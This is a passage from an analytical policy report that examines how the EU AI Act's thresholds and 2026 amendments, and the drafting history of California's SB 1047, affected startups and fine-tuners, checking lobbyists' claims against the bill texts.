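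Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that if a modification stays below the one-third threshold, perhaps nobody will update the model's documentation, even though new training data can change its biases and risks. The law firm also reads the guidelines as leaving an exception for modified models that startups sell under their own name or trademark, as many do. The guidelines do not bind courts, so only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

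Some researchers consider a test based only on compute too lenient, because a little fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose combining a compute threshold with an assessment of whether the change creates or increases a risk. This would catch some dangerous modifications that the Commission's test misses, but every small modifier would have to assess risk instead of only calculating compute. Hacker and Holweg would also give small firms simpler ways to comply.

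They would not relieve small firms of liability. They read the EU's revised Product Liability Directive to mean that a company that substantially modifies a model becomes its "manufacturer" and may have to pay for harm that a defect causes. A startup that is exempt from the AI Act's duties can therefore still fear being sued.

Legislators could also place the burden on the original developer. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) lists options such as requiring that developer to block fine-tuning above a set amount of computation, or to refuse access to customers who have broken the rules before. The modifier would then have no direct duty but might still lose the ability to do its work, the kind of indirect effect that critics of frontier AI rules often predict. The Commission's guidelines contain no such requirement.

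### What the 2026 amendments changed for smaller firms

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the Act, citing competitiveness. Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The resulting Regulation 2026/1744 appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

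The Act already made concessions to small and medium-sized enterprises, which in EU law have fewer than 250 employees and limited turnover or assets. They could use simplified technical documentation and a quality-management system suited to their size, and they faced lower maximum fines. The amendments extended these concessions to "small mid-caps", the next larger category of company.

For many breaches, the Act allows a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The limit is the higher figure for a large company and the lower one for a small company. A startup with a turnover of €10 million therefore risks at most €300,000. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million now risks at most €3 million, down from €15 million before the amendments.

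The simplified documentation and quality-management rules concern high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They do not cover a startup's duties as a provider of a general-purpose model. In the 2024 text, a separate article sets fines for model providers, without the lower ceiling for small firms. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026. The amendments also postponed the duties for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That delay applies to large and small companies alike.

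The relief therefore went mainly to firms that build and sell applications. These firms outnumber model developers and are far more typical of European startups, though they had been less prominent in the 2023 fight.

### Mistral above the line

Bloomberg reported, in an article carried by Fortune, that by January 2025 well-financed AI startups in Germany and Britain had faltered or stopped making major models, and Mistral was almost alone in Europe. Mistral has since grown much larger. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) puts its science team at about 300 people, so by headcount it no longer qualifies as a small or medium-sized enterprise. In July 2026 Microsoft agreed to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's European computing infrastructure. *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal* (Dastin)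 reports that the agreement included no new stake, and that Mensch would not comment on reported talks to raise money at a valuation of €20 billion.

Training Mistral's newest flagship, Large 4, very probably took more than the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Mistral used 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips for roughly two months, by Franzen's account. Each chip has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% of that speed, 3,800 chips perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 60 days, twice the threshold. The total would be below the threshold only if the chips averaged less than about 20% of their peak speed. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that Mistral continued training for three weeks before it released the weights in late October. That computation also counts toward the threshold.

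Large 3, the previous flagship, is a closer case. Mistral trained it on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, which would have taken about 96 days to reach the threshold at the same 40% utilization.

A provider above the threshold can still ask the Commission to remove its model from the upper tier by showing that it does not match the most advanced models. The Commission treats that standard as one that moves as those models improve, which helps a developer that trails the frontier. Mistral could cite a blind comparison of coding quality that it commissioned, in which professional raters gave Large 4 a score of 3.74 out of 5, against 4.22 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Its marketing would make the request harder to win, because it also advertises Large 4 as one of the world's strongest models for cybersecurity, with the highest score of any model on a test of reproducing and repairing software flaws.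 Mistral would bear the burden of proof, and the upper-tier duties would apply while the Commission decided.

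## The first drafts of California's SB 1047, February to June 2024

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. Unlike the European Parliament's 2023 draft, his bill had a compute threshold from the start. But it also had a performance test that small firms could one day have met, and it could have made developers responsible for other people's changes to their models. Wiener dropped the performance test and narrowed the responsibility for changes within five months. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists eight amended versions between the introduction and 3 July.

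### What the February text covered

As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) defined a covered model in three ways. A model qualified if it was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP "in 2024", if it could "reasonably be expected to have similar performance" on benchmarks that developers commonly use to compare models, or if it fell short on a particular benchmark but had "otherwise similar general capability".

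The text had no cost threshold, so a developer that trained a model at the compute threshold for $60 million would have had the same duties as one that spent $100 million. The $100 million figure was already in circulation, but only as an estimate. *California Introduces Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a note by the law firm Akin Gump from the day after the bill was introduced, put the cost of training a model at the compute threshold above that amount.

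Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which later versions called a "limited duty exemption". To make one, the developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to one. Hazardous capabilities included helping someone kill large numbers of people with a biological weapon, or cause $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer also had to allow for later modifications by other people and certify its conclusion under penalty of perjury.

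A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model, but it had to guard the weights against theft, be able to shut the model down, write and follow a safety protocol, and certify its compliance every year. Penalties could reach 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

### How a cheap model could have become a covered model

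Wiener had a good reason for including the performance clause. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis for a hearing on 2 April, explains that the clause was meant to stop better algorithms from making the compute threshold outdated. By then Wiener had reworded it to cover any model trained with enough computation to be expected to match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. This fixed the standard at the 2024 level, but the cost of reaching that level would keep falling.

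If better algorithms halved the necessary computation every year, a developer in 2029 could match a 10^26-FLOP model of 2024 with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, that would cost about $4.3 million, compared with $139 million for the 2024 model. If computing prices also fell by 28% a year, their long-run trend, the cost would be about $840,000. A startup could afford either sum, and the bill would still cover its model even though it used 97% less computation than the threshold.

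The startup could then try for the exemption. The bill offered a shortcut for a model that would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a non-covered model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities", or than a model that already had a positive safety determination. The first comparison would hardly ever have helped the startup, because its own model had met the 2024 standard and non-covered models were by definition weaker than that. But if a larger company had obtained a determination for a stronger model, the startup's burden would have been modest, perhaps a set of benchmark comparisons and a signed certificate.

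But the startup could not count on that. Companies at the frontier might have been unable to rule out hazards in their own models by 2029, or a specialised startup's model might have beaten the comparison model on a single benchmark, such as one for chemistry. In either case, the startup would have had to rule out hazardous capabilities on its own evidence or accept the full set of duties.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst then affiliated with Stanford's Hoover Institution, noticed the problem within days. In *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he wrote that a high compute threshold was supposed to limit the rules to large companies, but the performance clause meant "the bill applies to startups as well as large corporations". He pointed out that open-source developers were matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, with a small fraction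 of its parameters. He also called the provision on "similar general capability" baffling because the bill never defined the "relevant threshold" it referred to. That provision was gone from the bill by mid-April.

Ball was right about the performance clause, which threatened the startups of later years, but he overstated the bill's reach when he wrote that it would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models". The bill did not cover models below the 2024 standard, and Ball thought that 10^26 FLOP might be more than even GPT-4's training had used. According to the Senate analysis, developers had trained the largest models of the time with only about 10^25 FLOP.

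A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that there was "little to no certainty" about what the clause meant in practice. The Senate committee's staff largely agreed, writing that the definition "suffers from a lack of clarity" and asking who would decide which benchmarks counted. Wiener promised to make the definition clearer.

His answer on startups was less satisfactory. He told the committee that the bill applied only to a handful of developers whose models were "today costing in excess of $100 million", and that the "vast majority" of AI startups would have no new duties. This was true in April 2024, but the performance clause was meant to cover models that would later cost less. The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May with the clause still in it.

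The nine opponents listed in the April analysis were all trade associations. No startup, university or open-source project had registered opposition under its own name, though some may have belonged to the associations. The supporters included several small AI companies, such as Elicit and Imbue.

### Answering for someone else's fine-tuning

The February text set no limit on how much someone could modify a model before it stopped counting as a derivative. Only an "entirely independently trained" model fell outside the definition.

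Suppose a company spent $150 million on computation for a covered model, could not rule out hazards, and released the weights. A stranger then fine-tuned away the model's safeguards. The bill treated the stranger's version as a derivative and placed the main duties on the company. Before release, the company had to put "reasonable safeguards" in place to prevent anyone from turning the model into a derivative that caused a catastrophe. It also had to set reasonable requirements for people who developed derivatives. If the stranger's version caused a catastrophe, California's attorney general could sue the company for inadequate safeguards. The penalty for a first violation could reach $15 million, and a court could also award damages to the victims.

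The company could have avoided liability by showing that its safeguards were reasonable, but nobody knew what would count as reasonable for weights that anyone can alter. The definition also had no upper limit, so the company would have remained responsible even if the stranger had used more computation than the original training did. Large developers could fairly object to this, and so could the small actors who feared that large developers would stop releasing weights.

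The bill exempted fine-tuners from most of its requirements but, probably by oversight, required any "developer" to report safety incidents within 72 hours. That term covered anyone who created or owned a model, except end users and people building applications on models from elsewhere. Read literally, the bill might have required a graduate student who had fine-tuned a covered model to file a report. The June amendments limited the duty to developers of original models.

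Trade groups gave opposite accounts of how the bill treated derivative models. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition told the Senate committee that the bill "scopes in any fine-tuning by downstream customers and users", which was mostly wrong. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, complained that the bill's special treatment of derivative models would discourage new companies from training their own. This was a better reading of the text. As long as the bill kept the performance clause, a startup that trained an efficient model from scratch could have had full duties, while a rival that fine-tuned a large company's model would have had almost none.

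### Guarantees, perjury and the catch-22

In April the economics blog Marginal Revolution published a further objection from Ball, *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (Ball, 2024). He wrote that developers would have to guarantee under penalty of perjury that their models had no hazardous capability, which is very hard to do for a general-purpose tool. He had earlier compared the requirement to asking Apple to guarantee that nobody would cause serious harm with a MacBook it had not yet built.

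The difficulty was real, especially for open-weight models, but "guarantee" was too strong, because a developer that could not rule out hazards could still train its model under the heavier duties. Ball had also written in February that a developer who was wrong about a model's safety would be guilty of a felony. But perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, so an honest mistake would not have qualified. The March version added explicit protection for good-faith errors if the developer reported them promptly and stopped operating the model. Ball's April email also said the bill concerned models that cause "tens of millions in damage", but the text required at least $500 million.

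The Chamber of Commerce's coalition argued that developers had to determine that a model was safe before training it but could not test it until afterwards. The Senate committee replied that the bill only required them to decide *whether* they could make that determination. The version of 16 April, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), made even that step optional by changing "shall" to "may". The Chamber still repeated the argument in June, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) quoted it with approval as one reason to abolish the exemption.

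### The changes through 3 July

Wiener made the largest concessions to small developers on 5 June, two weeks after the Senate vote. The Assembly committee proposed further amendments at its hearing on 18 June, and the next version of the bill appeared two days later.

| Version | Change | Complaint it answered | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March | Tied the performance clause to 10^26-FLOP models of 2024; protected good-faith errors | Vague comparison; punishment for honest mistakes | Efficient future models from small firms |
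| 16 April | Made the safety determination before training optional | The catch-22 | Certification under penalty of perjury |
| 5 June | Added the $100 million cost threshold and deleted the performance clause | Startups with efficient models could become covered | Small firms' fine-tuning; for supporters of the bill, dangerous models that are cheap to train |
| 5 June | Stopped treating a model as a derivative once fine-tuning exceeded 25% of the original computation | Original developers' unlimited responsibility for modified copies | Responsibility for lighter fine-tuning |
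| 5 June | Asked for "reasonable assurance" of safety and narrowed the shutdown duty | Impossible guarantees; shutting down copies held by strangers | What counts as reasonable |
| 20 June | Replaced the 25% share with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Uncertainty about when a fine-tuner takes over responsibility | No cost threshold for the fine-tuner |
| 20 June | Abolished the limited duty exemption | The catch-22, again | Full duties even for a covered model that is plainly harmless |
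| 20 June | Let a new state agency move both compute thresholds from 2027, but not the $100 million | Fixed compute thresholds soon become outdated | The agency could lower the fine-tuning threshold |
| 3 July | Kept the $100 million and 3 × 10^25 FLOP thresholds | None of the complaints above | Original developers' responsibility for most modified copies |

The 5 June amendments removed the basis for the complaint about startups that train their own models. The startup in the 2029 example, whose training run cost $4.3 million or less, would no longer have had any duties. MultiState's policy newsletter from that week, *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, reports that the amendments responded to this worry about smaller models, and that supporters of regulation thought they weakened the bill. Wiener now said the bill left startups "free to innovate without any new burdens", a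 claim that had become accurate for newly trained models.

The shutdown duty had also worried open-source developers. The February wording extended it to all copies and derivatives in the custody, control or possession of "a person", without specifying which person. Accountable AI's *SB 1047*, a newsletter article defending the bill, concedes that the original language was incompatible with open models. The California Legislature's 5 June text excluded copies people obtained under a standard public licence, and the Assembly committee then limited the duty to derivatives the developer controlled.

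Ending the exemption both helped and hurt developers. They no longer had to certify under penalty of perjury that a model was harmless, but they lost the only way to free a harmless covered model from the bill's other duties. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a LessWrong essay that explains both the exemption and the performance clause, objects that the change raised costs without improving safety. The Assembly committee answered that the bill assumed risk above a certain amount of computation, so exempting some models above it made little sense. The loss mattered little to small actors once the $100 million threshold was in place.

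### The gap in the fine-tuning rules

Under the July definition, which Orrick (2024) quotes, companies that fine-tune still had a legitimate worry. A newly trained model had to pass both a compute and a cost threshold, but a fine-tuned version of a covered model had to pass only a compute threshold, 3 × 10^25 FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour, that much fine-tuning cost about $42 million, and it would cost about $8 million five years later if prices followed their long-run trend. The Assembly committee's assurance that the bill affected only models costing over $100 million was true of the original model, but a fine-tuner could reach the compute threshold while spending less than that.

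Switching from a percentage to a fixed threshold also mattered more for larger models. For an original model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the 25% rule and the fixed threshold gave similar results. For one trained with 10^27 FLOP, the fixed threshold was about an eighth of the 25% level, so a fine-tuner would have become responsible after using much less compute.

The agency could have used its new power to lower the fine-tuning threshold further. The committee doubted that an original developer could ensure that a model stayed safe after others fine-tuned it with up to nearly a third of the original computation. It cited leaked, possibly unreliable figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. According to OpenAI's own guidance, fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens, one 65-millionth of that amount, began to change a model's behaviour. If the agency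 had taken this evidence seriously, it might have cut the threshold sharply from 2027. That would have shifted responsibility from large developers to fine-tuners, many of them small.

Daniel Jeffries, who ran the AI startup Kentaurus AI, objected in July that officials "could move the threshold up or down" and that rules "can change overnight" (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*). "Overnight" was an exaggeration, since the agency could act only through regulations and not before 2027. His objection to a movable threshold was fair for companies that fine-tuned covered models, but not for those that trained their own for less than $100 million. Wiener resolved it in August by adding a $10 million floor for fine-tuning that no agency could change, according to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

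Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, told Goldman that the bill's aim of making developers more accountable matched his company's positions. But he objected that its drafting overlooked models trained by public bodies, philanthropic organisations and coalitions of researchers, which help scientists and regulators understand the technology. This objection was strong in February, because such a coalition might have cheaply trained a model that met the bill's performance standard within a few years. By the time Goldman's article appeared on 15 July, a coalition would have had to spend more than $100 million on computation for a new model, or tens of millions on fine-tuning a covered one, for the bill to apply. His objection still applied to unusually well-funded public projects and to researchers who relied on larger developers' models. Among other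 objections, Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* argued that the duty to prevent harmful downstream modifications would still make large open-source models hard to develop or use in California.

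## The startup campaign against SB 1047, June to August 2024

Startups and their investors campaigned hardest against SB 1047 after 5 June 2024, when Wiener added the $100 million cost threshold, which exempted nearly all of them. Trade associations had led the opposition until then. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed associations of land title companies, fuel retailers and suppliers of roadwork barricades among the bill's opponents for its hearing on 18 June, but no AI startups.

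### Two investors and a senator

Y Combinator, a San Francisco firm that buys small stakes in very young companies, published an open letter against the bill within days of the hearing. More than 140 companies signed it, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Luther Lowe, the firm's head of public policy, said founders had put the letter together in less than 48 hours and called it the voice of "Little Tech". The signatories warned that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). They also warned that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software.

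The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) set up a campaign site named Stop SB 1047 and released an open letter. On 19 June it also published *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, a podcast interview in which one of its partners asked listeners to read the bill, call their assembly member and post their objections online (Midha, 2024).

In its open letter, a16z predicted a chilling effect on "the small business entrepreneurship that makes California what it is today", according to Fortune (2024). A later *Open Letter*, in which 228 signatories asked for a veto, contained almost the same sentence. The two letters probably shared a draft, though the signatories may well have agreed with every word. Two of the first three signatories, the computer scientists Ion Stoica and Matei Zaharia, had co-founded Databricks, an AI company that a16z had backed since 2013.

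Nichole Rocha, a technology policy advocate who followed the bill closely, considered Y Combinator's campaign particularly influential, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Startups Get Their Own DC Advocate With Y Combinator's Luther Lowe* (2024). After the veto, *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* thanked Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, and Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, for organising the opposition.

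Wiener (2024) answered both firms on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He called the jail claim "categorically false" and said the bill did not cover startups. He wrote that he had first asked Y Combinator for its views in 2023 and that neither firm had yet proposed detailed changes.

Wiener also made mistakes. He wrote that the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, although he acknowledged elsewhere in the letter that developers who fine-tuned models with "massive amounts of compute" would also have duties. He told founders that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe occurred, but according to the committee's summary, the bill also allowed suits over an imminent threat to public safety.

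Andreessen Horowitz (2024) disputed his account on 2 August in a 14-page letter signed by its chief legal officer. Four of the letter's claims were about startups and can be checked against the bill's 3 July text, which was then the current draft.

### Money raised and money spent on one model

According to a16z, the $100 million floor was "largely meaningless" because even early-stage AI startups "routinely" spent more than that on training. As evidence, the firm cited startups, including several it had invested in, that had raised well over $100 million from investors.

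The bill's thresholds were based on the computation used to train one model, priced at the average market rate for cloud computing when training began, not on how much money a company had raised. A startup also spends investors' money on salaries, data, experiments and servers to run its models for customers, and it may train several models with the rest. If a startup raised $150 million and spent $90 million of it on three training runs of equal size, each run would cost $30 million, less than a third of the cost threshold. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, each run would use about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the compute threshold.

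A few young companies did operate on the necessary scale. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and in May 2024 it announced a $6 billion funding round with a16z among the investors. xAI was young enough to count as a startup, and a16z could fairly have said that the bill would soon reach companies like it, but not that they were early-stage startups with routine costs. In a footnote, a16z used OpenAI, which investors then valued at more than $80 billion, as its example of a startup with little money left for lawyers after paying for computation.

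In the June podcast, Midha had also objected that small teams could not afford to work out whether the $100 million floor included researchers' salaries, data, human feedback and earlier training runs. Most of this was already clear from the bill's text, which counted only "the cost of that quantity of computing power" and so left out salaries and the purchase of data. It was less clear whether failed runs counted. A developer close to $100 million would have needed legal advice on that, but one spending $5 million would not.

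### Who counted as a developer

The second claim was that the bill set no threshold for "covered model derivatives", so the law would apply to anyone who altered a covered model "in any way". According to a16z, this would include startups that build on open-source models.

The bill defined derivatives of covered models broadly. Foley & Lardner (2024) wrote that these included copies modified without fine-tuning and copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A startup that connected a covered model to its own search tool would have created a derivative.

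The bill placed its safety duties on a "developer", and a16z's argument omitted the bill's definition of that term. Since 20 June, it had meant a person who performs the initial training of a covered model, or who fine-tunes one with enough computation to create a new covered model. A startup that downloaded a covered model, fine-tuned it with 10^24 FLOP and sold the result would not have been a developer, so it would have owed the state no safety protocol, audit or certification. The broad definition of derivatives made the *original* developer responsible for what others did with its model, which might have led that developer to restrict access. a16z described this indirect effect on startups as a direct duty.

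The claim would have been stronger in early June, when the bill still counted almost anyone who created or owned a model as a developer.

Y Combinator's letter had a similar gap. Its signatories wrote that courts could apply the bill to Google's search algorithm or to "pedestrian software", and a16z later warned that the bill's definition of artificial intelligence might cover ordinary tools. The definition was broad, but the bill's safety rules applied only to software that also passed the thresholds for a covered model.

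a16z, not Wiener, was right about fine-tuning. The firm wrote that the bill applied to fine-tuned models "regardless of training costs", and as the bill stood on 2 August, that was true once the fine-tuning reached 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Few startups could have afforded that much fine-tuning at the time, but the price would fall and the new state agency could lower the threshold.

### Would growing computation sweep in startups?

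a16z argued that the bill would soon reach many more companies. It counted at least three models that already exceeded 3 × 10^25 FLOP: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and, by estimate, OpenAI's GPT-4. It predicted that the number of models covered by the law would "at least triple within the year".

None of those models would have been covered. The threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, while a new model had to exceed 10^26. Wiener had pointed out a month earlier that no publicly released model had done so, so there was no existing number of covered models to triple. The three developers were also poor examples of the small firms that a16z said it was worried about.

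The firm added that more than 40 models had exceeded 10^23 FLOP in 2023, up from fewer than 10 in 2021. That much computation is a thousandth of the bill's threshold and cost about $140,000 at 2024 prices.

Its larger argument was that training computation was growing 4.1-fold a year and that Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, made it "a virtual certainty" that the bill would soon cover many startups. This would have been a good argument against a threshold based on compute alone. But the bill also had a $100 million spending threshold, and cheaper chips would have made startups less likely to reach it, because a developer could do more computation for the same money. That threshold would also have risen with inflation from 2026.

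The growth figure mostly reflects higher spending. If the computation that a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, it grows about 1.4-fold a year. For total computation to grow 4.1-fold a year, spending on each model has to grow almost threefold. A startup that spent $10 million on its largest model in 2024 and increased its spending at that rate would have crossed both thresholds in a little over two years. Investors should care about such a company and had reason to object to the duties it would face, but it would first have had to find $100 million for a single training run.

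Both a16z documents compared the bill to the export controls of the 1990s, which classed as supercomputers some machines that today's phones easily outperform. Those controls limited how fast a machine could calculate, while SB 1047 counted the total operations in a training run. The iPhone 14 performs 15.8 trillion operations a second by a16z's figure, so it would need about 200,000 years to reach the bill's threshold of 10^26. The podcast's interviewer confused the two measures, describing the threshold as a number of operations "per second".

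Midha also argued in the podcast that developers would soon match the abilities of a 10^26-FLOP model with much less computation, so the threshold "would quickly expand to cover many more models". The performance clause had created that danger, but Wiener had deleted it two weeks earlier. Without the clause, an efficient model trained with less computation stayed below the threshold.

a16z also objected that the state agency could change the compute thresholds with "no requirements or guardrails". But the committee's amendments required the agency to follow the scientific literature and international standards, consider comments from academics and the open-source community, and target the models with the greatest risk of causing critical harm. The agency also could not change the $100 million floor. For fine-tuning, however, those general instructions were the only protection, so a16z had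 good reason to want a fixed one.

### The jail claim

Y Combinator's signatories wrote that the penalty of perjury meant developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Perjury requires a statement the signer knows to be false. In California it is a felony with a sentence of up to four years.

The June text required the developer of a covered model to certify within 30 days of release that it had complied with the bill, and to file another certification every year. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the annual certification. An officer could have gone to prison for concealing a test result, but not for honestly failing to foresee how a criminal would use the model, because perjury requires a statement the signer knows is false. Engineers who did not sign a certification faced no risk of perjury.

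Executives could still have gone to prison under the bill for lying to the state about a very large model, and Y Combinator would have been correct if it had written that. From the New World, a newsletter opposed to the bill, quoted a Senate Appropriations Committee estimate that wider use of felony perjury would add "hundreds of thousands of dollars" to county incarceration costs.

In August a16z made a more careful version of the argument. It accepted that perjury "requires purposeful conduct" but noted that officers would have to swear to judgements, such as how much harm a model might reasonably cause and how likely the safety protocol was to fail. Cautious lawyers would advise them to list every conceivable danger, making the certifications less informative. Companies do pad legal disclosures in this way, and a16z cited accounting research in which disclosure beyond some point led analysts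 to worse decisions. The criticism was sound, but it applied to officers of companies with covered models. The firm's observation that the clause had "no carve out for startups" was strictly true, because the exemption depended on the thresholds and not on whether a company called itself a startup.

It also complained that no government had ever made software developers certify risks under penalty of perjury "even before those products are made commercially available". Under the June text, the certifications were due after release.

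Wiener removed the perjury provision in August. The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), requires a senior officer to sign an annual "statement of compliance" for the attorney general and does not mention perjury. The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* concluded that no criminal penalties remained. The critics had thus helped get the clause removed by describing it falsely, though a16z's narrower objection was a reasonable argument for removing it.

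### Engine's argument from competition

Engine, a startup lobbying group with early ties to Google, sent Wiener a more candid letter on 6 August. Engine (2024) agreed that the bill would apply to only a "very small handful" of developers if it were already in force. It mainly worried that the bill would hurt startups as customers. Startups buy access to models or build on free ones, so they benefit when many developers compete on price and quality. If the bill discouraged some companies from training large models or releasing them openly, startups would have fewer and more expensive models to choose from.

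The argument that the bill would hurt startups indirectly was coherent, and exempting startups could not fully answer it. Its strength depended on how many developers the bill would have deterred. A company about to spend more than $100 million on computation could afford to write a safety protocol, so the cost of compliance alone was unlikely to stop it. Fear of liability for other people's misuse was a more plausible deterrent, especially for developers that released their models' weights.

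Engine weakened its case by objecting to a version of the bill that no longer existed. It wrote that developers would have to certify safety before training, which it called "guesswork at best". Wiener had accepted the removal of the pre-training exemption on 18 June. The July text still required developers to have a safety protocol before training, with a plan for testing the model, but they did not have to certify that the model was safe.

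Engine expected computing costs to fall and regulators to adjust the thresholds in ways that covered more companies. It was right about fine-tuning, for which the bill still set no minimum dollar cost, but wrong to suggest that a regulator could extend the rules to startups that trained their own cheap models.

In its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024), written the same day, the National Venture Capital Association warned that "even a slight migration of AI startups" out of California could reduce the state's tax revenue. But a startup with no duties under the bill had little reason to migrate. The association also described the bill as an attempt to prevent "any kind of foreseeable harm", although it concerned only catastrophic harms.

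### Signatories, supporters and investments

The companies that signed Y Combinator's letter very likely would have had no duties under the bill that summer. No publicly released model had reached 10^26 FLOP, so none of the signatories had released a covered model, and none could have fine-tuned someone else's. One could in theory have been training such a model privately, but Y Combinator's standard investment was $500,000, and a training run at the cost threshold would have taken 200 times that.

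Some startups supported the bill. The committee's list of supporters included AE Studio, Depict.ai, Elicit and General Agents, along with two small venture capital firms, Lionheart Ventures and Mythos Ventures. Simon Last, a co-founder of the software company Notion, also backed it. Notion was no longer small, as investors had valued it at $10 billion in 2021, but it built its AI features on other companies' models, so it had much the same interest in cheap, varied models as the startups Engine described. Musk wrote in late August that California should probably pass the bill, although it was more likely to cover xAI than almost any other startup.

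Far more startups publicly opposed the bill than supported it, but the number of signatures is a poor measure of how founders would have judged the text itself. Many founders probably learned about the bill from Y Combinator, which owned part of their companies and had told them the bill might send them to jail.

In its August letter, a16z disclosed that it managed more than $35 billion and held investments in nearly 100 AI development firms, some of them open-source developers. It did not name the firms or mention that its co-founder, Marc Andreessen, sat on the board of Meta, one of the companies most likely to have direct duties under the bill. In the podcast transcript, Midha praised Mistral and Facebook for releasing their weights without mentioning that a16z had led Mistral's funding round in December 2023. A standard legal notice below the transcript did link to a list of a16z's investments.

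a16z was therefore defending investments in companies on both sides of the thresholds, though only those above or about to cross them needed protection from the bill's direct duties. This doesn't establish whether the firm's reading of the bill was right. Midha proposed "zero liability at the model layer", which a higher threshold would not have achieved because the largest developers would still have been liable.

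### How the large developers described the harm

Meta, the large developer with the most prominent open-weight models, emphasized the bill's effect on small firms in its letter. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, wrote to Wiener in June that the bill would deter innovation and discourage the release of models such as Llama, The Markup reported. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes Meta's argument that the bill would also close off "a key avenue for small businesses and startups to compete". Wiener replied that the bill "doesn't cover startups."

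That did not answer Meta's warning about startups. Many startups used Llama, which had more than 300 million downloads, and they would have lost access to new versions if Meta had stopped releasing them. But Meta would have made that decision itself, in response to its own legal risk. Its warning was therefore partly a statement of what it might do if the bill passed, and legislators had reason to ask how much liability would lead it to withhold a model.

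Google warned that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". The complaint was about the business climate for all developers, but Google was one of the few that the bill would have regulated. Microsoft also wrote to legislators at length. The Markup found that the letters from Google, Meta and Microsoft said little about the bill's protections for whistleblowers. Those protections placed obligations on large developers but not on the startups that used their models.

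On 21 August, after Wiener had announced his last major amendments, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California, and that Congress should set the rules instead. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill, according to Longterm Wiki's summary. Entrepreneurs were only a small part of Kwon's argument. The preference for federal law did not depend on their situation, and OpenAI could state it openly as a company that expected to be regulated.

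### The August amendments and the opposition that remained

Wiener announced the amendments on 15 August, and they appeared in the bill's 19 and 22 August versions. The most important change for small firms was a $10 million spending threshold for fine-tuning, which applied on top of the existing threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. According to the supporters' summary, anyone who spent less on fine-tuning "has no obligations under the bill".

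The new $10 million floor made no immediate difference, because fine-tuning at the compute threshold already cost about $42 million. It would have started to matter after a little over four years of falling prices, or as soon as the state agency lowered the threshold. At 2024 prices, $10 million bought about 7 × 10^24 FLOP of fine-tuning, so the agency could not have regulated anyone who used less. The floor dealt with a16z's strongest complaint about the bill's effect on startups thirteen days after a16z sent its complaints.

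Read literally, the bill's final text counted a lightly fine-tuned copy of a model as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million, which left the status of cheap fine-tuning unclear. Wiener almost certainly did not intend this, but the drafting error could not have created duties for small fine-tuners, who did not count as developers under any reading of the bill.

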